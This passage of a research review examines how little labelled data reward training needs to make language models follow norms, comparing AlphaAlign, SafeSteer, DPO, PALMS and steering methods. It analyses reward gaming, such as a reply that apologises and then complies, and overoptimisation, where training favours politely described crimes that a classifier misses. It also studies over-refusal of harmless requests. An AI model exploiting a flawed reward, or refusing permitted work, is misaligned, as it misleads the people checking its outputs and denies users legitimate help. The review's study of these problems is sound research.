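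Both three-billion-parameter models became better at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that resemble them. Merely reacting to alarming words would not produce both improvements. The larger Qwen model, however, became more likely to refuse the harmless requests. Llama lost 8.3 points in maths, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of general ability as maintained or improved.

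Some of the gains may not come from the reward. During training, every prompt came with instructions to consider safety first, which included the sentence "Sorry, I can't comply". The results table doesn't include the original models with these instructions but no training, so the instructions' share of the improvement is unknown. XSTest may also have helped with the look-alikes, since it contains requests of the same type.

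The phrase search that determines the reward is also used in grading, where it checks each reply before a second model, Llama Guard, classifies it as harmful or not. A reply such as "I'm sorry you're locked out. Here's how to pick your neighbour's lock" would earn the reward for refusing and might also pass the test.

### Models without the habit of refusing

The developers of these chat models had already trained them to refuse harmful requests, so the results can't show what pretraining alone provides. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B, using only the safety reward. They report that it became safer than the chat version Qwen's developers had made from it. It recognised harmful requests early in training, and then refused fewer harmless ones. One test prompt was a request, framed as dystopian fiction, for a virus that kills plants and animals. The developers'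 chat version began to comply, while the newly trained model refused and gave a reason.

Among the AlphaAlign experiments, this run is the best evidence for the claim, though it covers only one base model. The instructions probably mattered even more here, because a base model may never refuse unless the prompt supplies the refusal sentence. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, when the web already contained many chatbot conversations, so its training data probably included far more refusals than GPT-2's did.

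Li and colleagues state that SafeSteer needs a model that can already refuse harmful requests, which modern chat models can do but purely pretrained models can't. This is compatible with the AlphaAlign result, because a base model may detect that a request is harmful without tending to refuse it.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used an intermediate case, chat models that other developers had altered to remove refusals. They argue that such a model has to learn safe behaviour entirely from the new training. But a model can lose the habit of refusing and still know what is harmful, and their results for individual topics suggest that these models kept much of that knowledge.

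Each model was trained on about 7,400 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe reply. Only about 150 of these prompts (2.1%) concerned malware and cyberattacks. After training with the best method tested, the models still gave harmful replies to 3.8% of test requests on this topic, compared with 5.3% for privacy violations, which made up 10% of the training prompts. The harmful reply rate was 7.5% across all topics with less than 5% of the training prompts and 4.4% across the better-covered topics. A few dozen or a few hundred examples per topic were therefore nearly as good as a thousand or more, as one would expect if the models already grouped these topics together.

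The models did much worse on two of the rare topics, giving harmful replies to 15.0% of requests about political campaigning and 18.7% of requests for professional advice, such as medical or legal help. Rules about whether a chatbot should write campaign material come mostly from companies' usage policies and are rarely discussed in ordinary writing, so models may need more labels to learn them than to learn widely shared judgements about harm. The requests may also have been harder, so the comparison is only suggestive. If such rules do need more labels, many norms may too, because the customs of a particular society or fictional world are often more like company policies than like widely shared judgements about harm.

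### What the small numbers leave out

Papers that report needing little data often count only one of the several kinds they used. In their work on polite rewriting, Yu and colleagues report needing only 20% of the human annotations. Their dataset has about 11,000 toxic posts, each with a polite version written by a person. They sampled 20% of the training pairs, about 2,200, dropped those whose rewrite strayed too far from the original meaning, and trained the model on the remaining sampled pairs. The GRPO stage then used all the toxic posts without their rewrites.

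But the reward for GRPO came partly from a toxicity classifier that Yu and colleagues had trained on labelled sentences from the full training set. The classifier's non-toxic examples were presumably the human rewrites, including those left out of the first stage. The team also used 1,000 training examples to choose settings for the first stage. So the result doesn't show that 2,200 annotations are enough for the whole procedure. The method still saves work for someone who has many sentences labelled toxic or non-toxic but few rewrites, since labelling a sentence takes much less work than rewriting it.

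The final models scored 69.6 (Llama 3.1) and 68.3 (Qwen2.5) on the combined measure of politeness, meaning and fluency. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the rewrites gave 65.4 and 66.9. With 10% of the pairs instead of 20%, Llama still scored 68.5. The reward stage helped more on unfamiliar text. On posts from two other datasets, Qwen scored 51.9 and 71.4, compared with 40.6 and 65.6 after fine-tuning alone. The human rewrites scored only 65.4 on the original dataset, so the automatic measure probably misses some of what makes a rewrite good.

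SafeSteer's headline figure is 100 harmful prompts. It replaces the reward with distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher is the model with the refusal direction added, which refuses nearly everything. The student starts as the same model without it and writes eight replies to each of the 100 prompts. At each position in a reply, the loss is

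L = Σ p_s(v) log(p_s(v) / p_t(v))

where p_s(v) and p_t(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token v. The sum covers only 50 tokens, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". Li and colleagues found these automatically by looking for tokens that the refusal direction makes much more likely. Matching the teacher on every token would interfere with unrelated abilities, and when they tried it, the models' scores in maths and programming mostly fell.

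The restriction also changes where the loss is lowest. Summed over all tokens, the loss is the usual KL, which is lowest when the student copies the teacher. For a single token, the derivative is log(p_s/p_t) + 1, so the loss is lowest at p_s = p_t/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. The loss therefore moves the student only part of the way towards a teacher that refuses everything, which may help explain why the student still answers harmless questions.

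Attack success, averaged over seven test sets, fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B. The effect was smaller for Llama 3.2 3B (5.3% to 4.1%) and almost absent for Llama 3 8B (3.75% to 3.54%). All four models already refused most harmful requests, so there was little room for improvement. After training, Qwen2.5-7B also refused 22 of the 805 harmless instructions, up from 11. The method failed badly when Li and colleagues chose the 50 tokens from replies by the unsteered Llama 3 8B. Those tokens were mostly line breaks, and attack success on one test set rose from 1% to 75%.

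| | Labelled data | Texts sampled for training | Supplied by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | About 6,000 prompts, plus XSTest | Up to 25,600 in 200 steps | Refusal training in the chat models, a helpfulness reward model |
| Yu and colleagues | About 2,200 rewrites before filtering, plus toxicity labels from the full training set | Roughly 200,000 | General training of the chat models, a model that compares meanings |
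| Li and colleagues | 100 harmful prompts for training, 160 harmful and 160 harmless ones to find the direction | 800 | Refusal training in the chat models |
| Kumar and colleagues | About 7,400 pairs of replies | None, except one reply per prompt to rank the pairs | Chat models with refusals removed, GPT-4o-mini to check the labels |

The last column is hard to measure but probably accounts for most of the human effort. The 420 prompts in SafeSteer were enough because developers had already trained the models to refuse. Someone starting from a base model would have to do that training too.

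### Varying the number of pairs

None of the budgets above shows how results change as reward data shrinks. Kumar and colleagues tested this directly, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which expresses the reward of a reply as β log(π(y) / p(y)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. For a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻, the loss is

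L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺) / p(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / p(y⁻)))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one.

Kumar and colleagues changed the order of the training pairs. They had the untrained model answer each prompt and used a small language model to measure how similar its answer was to each reply in the pair. If the answer was closer to the safe reply, the pair counted as easy. Training went from easy to hard in three stages, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model replaced the reference model p. Across three models with three training runs each, the rate of harmful replies on new test sets fell to 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO with the pairs in random order.

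They then repeated the training with smaller fractions of the full set of about 8,700 pairs (100% in the table). The table gives the average share of harmful replies over three test sets.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, 100% of pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Easy to hard, 50% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Easy to hard, 75% | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Easy to hard, 100% | 11.4% | 4.0% |

For Llama, half the pairs worked about as well as all of them. Qwen, a model of the same size, gave harmful replies to almost half the requests when trained on half the pairs, but to very few when trained on all of them. The number of pairs that is enough for one model may therefore be far too small for another.

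Each figure comes from a single training run, and results can vary a lot between runs. In the main experiments, Qwen's rate with random order on one test set had a standard deviation of about 10 points across three runs. Kumar and colleagues did not try random order with 50% or 75% of the pairs, so it isn't clear how many labels the ordering itself saves.

The Qwen results also bear on whether training draws out a distinction the model can already make. After training on half the pairs, the model gave the safe reply a higher probability than the unsafe one in 84.4% of held-out pairs. Training on all of them raised this only to 89.6%, while harmful replies fell from 46% to 4%. The model was already fairly good at telling the replies apart while it still often complied with harmful requests, so much of the later training seems to have changed whether it acted on the difference. Its accuracy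 before any training would be better evidence, but Kumar and colleagues don't report it.

The pairs needed extensive cleaning. Kumar and colleagues kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs from two widely used datasets. In one dataset, 82% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two replies was safer. In the other, 87% of the rejected replies were safe and had often been rejected because they were less helpful. GPT-4o-mini sorted the pairs and graded the trained models. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of the 200 replies checked, and nearly all its errors were harmful replies that it had labeled safe.

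On a larger set of 45,175 pairs, training on half the data in order of difficulty did better than ordinary DPO on all of it, even for Qwen. But that half is more than twice the size of the entire first set, so the number of pairs may matter more than the percentage used.

### Getting more from each sample

Besides labels, reward training needs sampled texts and computing time, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both in *RL-IF*. One of their experiments resembles the GPT-2 work of 2020 more closely than anything above. In it, GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, continued prompts. A classifier scored each continuation for toxicity, and PPO with a KL penalty updated the model.

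For each training sample z, they ask how the final model would have differed without it:

influence of z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

Here f is the negative of an estimate of the model's expected reward, so a negative influence means training would have gone better without the sample. Repeating the training once per sample would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues approximate the influence by calculating how a small change in one update would carry through the later ones. They train for a few rounds, discard the samples with the most negative influence, go back to the start of those rounds and train again on the rest.

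Although this means training twice, the model reached a given level of toxicity more than three times as fast on average as with ordinary PPO. The method saved no human labels, since the classifier was already trained. It also uses the reward to decide which samples are useful. If the classifier wrongly accepts some kind of sentence, samples that teach the model to write such sentences will look helpful and stay in the training set.

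### Refusing a request and writing a story

Most of these results concern chatbots that refuse harmful requests, and several of the shortcuts that reduce the data they need do not work for normative prose. AlphaAlign labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, so the right kind of response is known before the model writes anything. A story opening such as "The guard found a stranger asleep in the storeroom" can't be labeled this way, because whether the text is normative depends on what the guard does next. A classifier, a grader or a person therefore has to judge every continuation.

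Refusals are also easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues could detect them with about twenty phrases, and Li and colleagues could promote them with 50 tokens. No similar list exists for decent behaviour. "She picked up the knife" can appear in a scene about a murder or one about making a sandwich, and a loss limited to words like "knife" would suppress both.

Safety training may make a model worse at fiction, because it rewards the model for distrusting requests framed as stories. Zhang and colleagues show their model refusing a request for silly cheating strategies in a fictional school competition, and they count this as a success. The prompt did ask the model to begin with instructions for cheating in an exam, so a chatbot could reasonably refuse. A model meant to write comic fiction should write a funny scene, perhaps one in which the cheats get caught.

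Knowledge of norms may also help less in fiction. A recent model has almost certainly learned that people disapprove of kicking a sleeping man. It has also learned that cruel guards in adventure stories do such things, so a base model that predicts the kick may be correctly predicting what happens in the genre. In that case, the reward has to train the model to avoid text to which it correctly assigns a high probability, which is a different task from training it to recognize that the text describes something bad.

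The two experiments closest to normative prose, one on GPT-Neo's continuations and one on rewriting toxic posts, both targeted toxicity. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly, partly because the training data contains few examples of it. So neither experiment shows how much reward data a model would need to stop describing non-normative behaviour in polite language.

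Researchers could test how little reward data later models need by giving a recent base model the science-fiction prompts from 2020 and building scorers from 50, 100, 200 and 400 of the labelled sentences. They could do several training runs at each size and a control run without the reward, then have people rate the resulting stories to see where the benefit of more labels levels off.

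## Reward training compared with example texts and control during generation

A few hundred labelled sentences can train a scorer for reinforcement learning. Researchers can also use a small set of human judgements to train the language model directly, on good examples or on pairs of better and worse texts, or to build a second model that corrects the language model's word choices during generation. Nobody seems to have tried all of these methods with the same norm labels. Most available comparisons concern toxicity, and many use far more data.

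### Eighty written answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) changed GPT-3's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers to questions. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as violence, health and relationships, and set out the position the model should take on each. On violence, for example, it should oppose threats and encourage people at risk to seek help. They then wrote questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in line with these positions.

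The training set had 80 questions with one answer each. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI claims to have mitigated bias and toxicity in GPT-3* gives the number of questions as 76, but Solaiman and Dennison's preprint and the final paper both give 80.

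The answers are between 40 and 340 words long, so the set contains at most about 27,000 words. GPT-3 learned them by ordinary next-word training, with answer words counting ten times as much as question words. The largest model went through the set twice in batches of four, for only 40 updates. The finished model takes no more computation to run than the original. The writer can judge each answer as a whole, but training includes no evaluation of the model's own text.

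Solaiman and Dennison tested models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on 40 new questions. Three raters scored how well each answer matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher than the originals, and the largest model gained the most. For 34 of the 40 questions, the training set contained nothing similar. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model drew on related text from pretraining, which is similar to how later researchers explain safety training with little data.

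The PALMS paper also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These models' toxicity scores fell between those of the original and the PALMS models, so well-written text alone explains part of the improvement. But the control passages were not answers to questions. A base model may follow a question with more questions or a forum argument, and fine-tuning on 80 calm answers teaches it to reply calmly, whatever values the answers express. Eighty equally careful answers on neutral subjects would have been a better control.

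The human ratings of SENSEI come closer to a direct comparison than PALMS, which has no reward-trained model and does not involve stories. When thousands of moral examples were available for ordinary fine-tuning, adding a reward made almost no difference that people could notice.

### Pairs instead of a reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Kumar and colleagues used for safety training, needs a better and a worse continuation of the same prompt. The 2020 science-fiction labels each apply to a single sentence, so they don't provide such pairs, but a classifier trained on them could create some. If the model writes four continuations of a prompt and the classifier flags one, pairing it with each of the others gives three pairs. People can also compare continuations directly. With either method, the classifier or person can assess both complete texts, and the trained model needs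 no extra computation during generation.

In DPO's loss, −log σ(m), the margin m measures how far training has shifted probability from the worse text to the better one. Each update raises the log probability of the better text and lowers that of the worse one, both with the weight βσ(−m). This weight is β/2 at the start, when m is zero, and shrinks as the model separates the two texts. In the clerk example, with β = 0.5 and a pair that ranks helping above insulting, a first step of size 1 raises the logit for helping by 0.25 and lowers the logit for insulting by the same amount. The probability of helping rises from 50% to 59.7%, and that of insulting falls from 30% to 21.7%. Walking away is acceptable, but it wasn't in the pair, so its probability also falls, from 20% to 18.6%.

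DPO's weight on each labeled pair never reaches zero, so if the labels always prefer helping, the loss keeps falling until the insult has no probability left. With the same β, the optimum for a reward of 0 or 1 leaves the insult at 5.5%. DPO reaches the same balance only if the labels prefer helping about 73% of the time. A small set of labels that all agree can therefore push DPO much further from the original model than one would expect from β, unless training stops early.

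### Correcting the next word

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts leave the main model's weights unchanged and intervene while it generates text. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a classifier that reads the model's activations. Before each word is chosen, PPLM calculates and applies a small change to the activations that should improve the classifier's score. GeDi uses a second language model that can generate either toxic or non-toxic text. For each possible next word, GeDi applies Bayes' rule to the second model's toxic and non-toxic probabilities to estimate how likely the text is to be non-toxic. It then makes the main model more likely to choose words for which this estimate is high.

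Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. They trained one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on non-toxic online comments, and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. The probability of the next word v is then proportional to

P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. Suppose the text so far is "The guard", and the main model gives "kicked" 30%, "woke" 50% and "left" 20%. The expert gives them 10%, 60% and 30%, and the anti-expert 20%, 50% and 30%. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, "kicked" falls to 7.5%, "woke" rises to 72.4% and "left" stays at about 20%.

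The bad examples matter a great deal. When the expert generated text alone, expected maximum toxicity (the average score of the worst of 25 continuations) was 0.485, only slightly below the 0.527 of untreated GPT-2 Large. Using the expert and the anti-expert together lowered it to 0.314. The anti-expert alone gave 0.352, but the text became less fluent. Imitating about 1.4 million harmless comments therefore reduced toxicity much less than comparing them with toxic ones. This is also an argument for reward training, which can learn from the model's own bad sentences.

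DExperts also worked with little data. Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 650 toxic comments and the expert on an equal amount of non-toxic text. Training took about three minutes on one graphics card, and toxicity fell to roughly GeDi's level of 0.363. This experiment is the closest match to the few hundred norm labels of 2020, and it needed no reinforcement learning. But several annotators had already labelled each comment, and rude language is easier to recognise from single words than betrayal is.

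The main disadvantage of control during generation is that it is slow. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long as the plain model to generate text, and PPLM takes 40 times as long. This delay recurs with every text, whereas fine-tuning and reward training are done once. SafeSteer avoids the delay by training the model to imitate a steered version of itself. Control during generation is more attractive when nobody can retrain the model. Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a small GPT-3 model through an interface that showed only the 100 most likely tokens, and toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293.

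All three methods act on the text so far and the next word. To steer exactly, a program would have to choose each word according to

P(v | text so far, normative) ∝ P(v | text so far) × P(normative | text so far, v)

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will be normative if the next word is v. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that calculating it requires summing over every possible ending, which is impossible for a real language model. For example, "The clerk reached into the drawer for his" could continue with "stamp" or "pistol". A method that scores only the words so far may not steer away from violence until "pistol" is a candidate, when an earlier sentence may already have left few peaceful continuations. Training with a reward for the finished text can also make the words that lead up to "pistol" less likely.

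TRACE estimates the missing factor with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that makes it possible to sum over all possible endings. To keep the sum manageable, its classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed weight and multiplies the weights together. "Shot" therefore gets the same weight in "shot the guard" and "shot the film". Yidou-Weng and colleagues improved this approach by using the main language model to inform the simpler one, and the resulting method takes only 14% longer than plain generation. The method accounts for how a text might end, but a product of word weights is a poor measure of whether the text follows norms, which depend on who does what to whom.

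### Why Peng and colleagues did not test PPLM

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for not comparing their results directly with PPLM's. They describe PPLM as trained for a fixed set of prompts, whereas their model can continue any sentence. They also object that PPLM works word by word, so it can't easily account for context, such as when a text quotes an insult to condemn it.

The point about prompts does not hold for PPLM in general, since Liu and colleagues later ran it on 1,000 different openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Working word by word is a weakness and gives reason to expect worse results from PPLM, but raters could have tested this by judging finished sentences from both models. The normative classifier has a similar limit because it evaluates only one sentence at a time.

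Peng and colleagues quote a result for PPLM, which reduced GPT-2's toxic language from about 10% to 6% with the prompts "black" and "asian". This relative reduction of 40% was not statistically significant. Their own training reduced toxic language from 52% to 32% for "asian" (a relative reduction of 38%) and from 70% to 50% for "black" (29%). These figures don't establish which method works better, partly because their GPT-2 started with a much higher rate of toxic language after they fine-tuned it on text that was half toxic.

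A proper comparison with PPLM might well have favoured reward training. In the test by Liu and colleagues, PPLM lowered expected maximum toxicity only from 0.527 to 0.520. But that test used a larger GPT-2 and measured toxicity, so how PPLM would do with a norm classifier is still unknown.

### One table with two baselines

Yidou-Weng and colleagues reprint GPT-2 Large results for many of these methods, including Quark, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022. Quark samples continuations, scores them and groups them from worst to best. It puts a special token for the group in front of each text and trains the model on all of them by ordinary next-word prediction, with a KL penalty. To generate text, the model starts from the token for the best group. Quark thus uses a reward and the model's own samples but no policy gradient, and it adds almost no computation during generation.

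In the table below, the untreated scores and relative reductions are additions to the reprinted results. Diversity is the share of distinct word pairs.

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Untreated model in the same test | Relative reduction | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | | | 0.87 | 25.6 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.527 | 1% | 0.86 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.527 | 31% | 0.84 | 60.0 |
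| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.527 | 40% | 0.84 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | probably 0.527 | 59% | 0.80 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | probably 0.527 | 63% | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.385 | 53% | 0.76 | 21.6 |
| Yidou-Weng and colleagues' method | 0.152 | 0.385 | 61% | 0.85 | 29.8 |

The reprinted scores make PPLM look worse than no treatment, 0.520 against 0.385, because the rows do not all come from the same test. The PPLM, GeDi and DExperts figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021, when untreated GPT-2 Large scored 0.527. The newer baseline of 0.385 already appears in *TRACE Back from the Future*, which took most of its other results from earlier papers and added its own DPO run. It took the PPO and Quark rows from work of 2021 and 2022 that followed the same procedure as DExperts, so their baseline was probably close to 0.527 too.

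Neither paper explains why the untreated model's score fell by 27%. Changes to Perspective are a likely cause, since the score of UDDIA's unchanged output fell by 29% when Pozzobon and colleagues resubmitted it. If so, a stricter detector scored the older methods. DPO has the best raw score of the three methods, but its reduction is smaller than PPO's and Quark's when each is measured against its own baseline. Comparing relative reductions corrects only roughly for the change in detector, which may have been larger for some kinds of text than for others.

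The evaluation also favours Quark and the method of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, because both learned from the scores of Perspective, the detector used to grade them. DExperts learned from human labels, so part of its disadvantage may come from differences between Perspective's scores and human judgments. In a human comparison, raters called DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, a far smaller contrast than the automatic scores suggest. Most continuations of harmless prompts are harmless, so the two models' outputs often differed little in toxicity.

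### Low perplexity and lost variety

PPO and Quark also have much lower perplexity (14.3 and 12.5) than the untreated model (25.6). These figures come from scoring the generated text with a larger GPT-2, so they could reflect either better fluency or repetition. *TRACE Back from the Future* treats them as a sign of repetitive or unnatural writing and describes the diversity of such models' output as extremely low.

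PPO and Quark produce text nearly as varied as that of DExperts, as measured by the shares of distinct word pairs (0.80, compared with 0.84 for DExperts) and distinct three-word sequences (0.84 for all three). A plausible explanation is that PPO and Quark choose safer words at each point without repeating the same sentences. DPO shows a clearer loss of diversity. Both of its scores are below 0.80, and the entropy of its continuations, a measure of how widely they vary for a given prompt, fell by about a quarter.

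Predictable text isn't always worse to read. When a GPT-4 model rated continuations from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the version trained with DPO scored 3.94 for fluency and the model without DPO scored 3.76, while variety fell only from 2.93 to 2.86. Readers may mind predictable prose more in fiction than in a 20-token continuation of a web page.

Training on a finely graded score will probably reduce variety somewhat. At the optimum under a KL penalty, a bland sentence with a toxicity score of 0.02 becomes more likely relative to a livelier one with a score of 0.10, even though both are harmless. A yes-or-no label gives both the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change. A coarse normative label may therefore reduce variety less than a toxicity score, if training gets close to that optimum.

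### Filtering and rewriting the training text

Another way to steer a model without a reward is to change the text it learns from. Liu and colleagues applied Gehman and colleagues' method, further training on non-toxic web documents, to GPT-2 Large. They used the least toxic 2% of a large corpus, about 150,000 documents. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.428, a smaller drop than with DExperts or GeDi.

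Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite hateful messages without the hate instead of discarding them. They used a smaller model trained on the original messages to identify words typical of those messages, then made those words less likely during the rewriting. They generated several versions of each message and kept the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning to the original. They then trained other models further on the rewritten messages.

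For GPT2-XL, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%. The abstract gives the starting value as 42%, but the results report 54% for the untreated model and 42% for two competing methods. Rewriting with a prompt alone, without suppressing any words, lowered the share only to 48%. On prompts that included abuse of people with disabilities, which was absent from the rewritten data, the share fell from 40% to 19%. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of diversity, fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22.

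Shao and colleagues argue that cleaning the pretraining data stops a model from learning toxicity. They tested only fine-tuning on rewritten examples, using models already pretrained on ordinary text, so their experiments don't test this claim. Tice and colleagues ran pretraining experiments that are stronger evidence that the mix of pretraining text matters, but they added documents about AI conduct rather than removing toxic ones.

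Rewriting text to remove norm violations would also be harder than rewriting it to remove insults. A hateful message can often keep its topic without the abuse. But if a story's plot depends on a poisoning, removing the poisoning makes it a different story, and a program that requires rewrites to keep a similar meaning should reject the new version.

### Effects on other abilities

Reward training can be expected to change a model less than imitation does, because it reinforces text that the model already writes, while examples may come from a writer whose style the model would rarely produce. In the clerk example, removing the insult and keeping the other continuations in their original proportions requires a KL of 0.36 nats. Training until the model matches examples in which the clerk always helps requires 0.69 nats. If those examples all used one sentence that the model originally wrote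 once in a thousand times, the figure would be 6.9 nats.

In practice, training rarely reaches the limit, and the number and size of the updates may matter more than the method. After 40 updates, the largest PALMS model stayed within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 ability tests, within two on five more and within three on the last. It scored below the original on 12 of the 18 tests, so there was probably a small loss. The longer fine-tuning by Shao and colleagues lowered their four models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. AlphaAlign's reward training made one model clearly worse at school maths and two others slightly better.

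These results come from different models and tests, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning changes a model less than training on example texts does. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and norm labels for both methods, and stop each when raters find the same share of non-normative text in its output. Otherwise, one method might change the model less only because it had reduced non-normative text less.

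## How a reward learned from few labels misleads training

Suppose 30% of a model's continuations of some prompt are non-normative, and the classifier misses one fifth of these. It flags the stabbings and robberies, which make up 24% of all continuations, but accepts the other 6%, in which someone commits a crime while acting politely, such as poisoning a guest's tea. For simplicity, assume it never flags an acceptable continuation. Flagged text gets a reward of 0, and all other text gets 1.

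The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.39 for text that passes and 1 for flagged text, so the new shares are

flagged = 0.24 / (0.76 × 7.39 + 0.24) = 4.1%

missed = (0.06 × 7.39) / (0.76 × 7.39 + 0.24) = 7.6%

Training has cut the true share of non-normative text from 30% to 11.7%, a smaller reduction than the five sixths the classifier measures. Polite crimes have risen from 6% to 7.6% of the text because they earn the same reward as acts of kindness. A weaker KL penalty would not solve this, because 7.9% of the text would still be non-normative even if the model never wrote another flagged sentence.

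### Why the old error rates stop working

Before training, the classifier catches 80% of the non-normative text, so dividing the flagged share by 0.8 gives the correct figure of 30%. After training, the classifier catches only 35% of it (4.1 of every 11.7 non-normative continuations), so the same correction gives 5.1%, less than half the true share of 11.7%.

The classifier would still give any particular sentence the same label as before. But the 80% was an average over a kind of crime it always catches and a kind it never catches, and training changed the proportions of the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats this as distribution shift. A reward model may predict people's preferences well on its training data and badly on text from the model it has helped to train.

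A different correction still works in this example. The reward treats all passing text alike, so 7.9% of that text is non-normative both before and after training. One can therefore measure how often passed and flagged sentences are really non-normative, and apply those rates to the new model's output. On the 2020 science-fiction results, this gives a non-normative share of about 16% after training, close to the 18.3% that raters found, whereas the usual correction gave an impossible negative share. The close match may be partly luck, and the method fails if training favours some passing sentences over others.

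Having people label a fresh sample from the trained model is safer. Of 300 continuations in the example, about 35 would be non-normative, and the classifier would have passed 23 of them. Those 23 are also the most useful additions to the classifier's training data. A second classifier, used only for testing, costs less than human labelling but would detect the problem only if it can recognise a polite poisoning as non-normative. Two classifiers trained on different halves of the same comic strip might both miss it.

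### When further training makes the text worse

With a yes-or-no reward, the true share in the example falls more slowly than the flagged share, but it never rises. A graded reward can do more damage. Suppose a reward model favours courteous language and gives politely described crimes a score of 1.5, acceptable text 1 and open violence 0. The table shows how the optimum changes as the KL penalty weakens.

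| | Open violence, yes-or-no reward | All non-normative text, yes-or-no reward | Open violence, graded reward | All non-normative text, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 10.4% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 21.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 4.1% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 21.8% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.6% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 39.0% |

With the graded reward, the text improves at first and then becomes worse than the original model's, even though the average reward rises throughout. This problem, called reward overoptimisation, can't be detected from the average reward.

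Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in GPT-3 models that answered general instructions. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the truth.

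They used PPO and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In both cases the true score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fit are

best-of-n: true score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/2b for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, best-of-n does best at d = 2.5, a KL of about 6 nats. By 25 nats it has lost the whole gain.

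Random error in the reward can't easily explain the fall. If the reward is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high reward partly selects for noise that happens to be positive. When the true score and the noise have equal variance, only half of any rise in reward comes from the true score, but the true score still rises. As Gao and colleagues point out, a decline requires some other kind of error, such as a consistent preference for courteous crimes.

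Training on pairs without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the true score. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

### What more reward data buys

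In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training reward models on more comparisons gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to that task. Two answers from one model to the same instruction can be almost equally good, whereas the 2020 science-fiction labels covered only sentences on which all raters agreed. Ziegler and colleagues got good results for positive tone with 2,500 comparisons. When they instead simulated the comparisons with a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews, they needed 20,000 to 60,000 to nearly match training directly on the classifier's scores.

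Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the responses' true quality, K is the KL divergence from the original model in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses.

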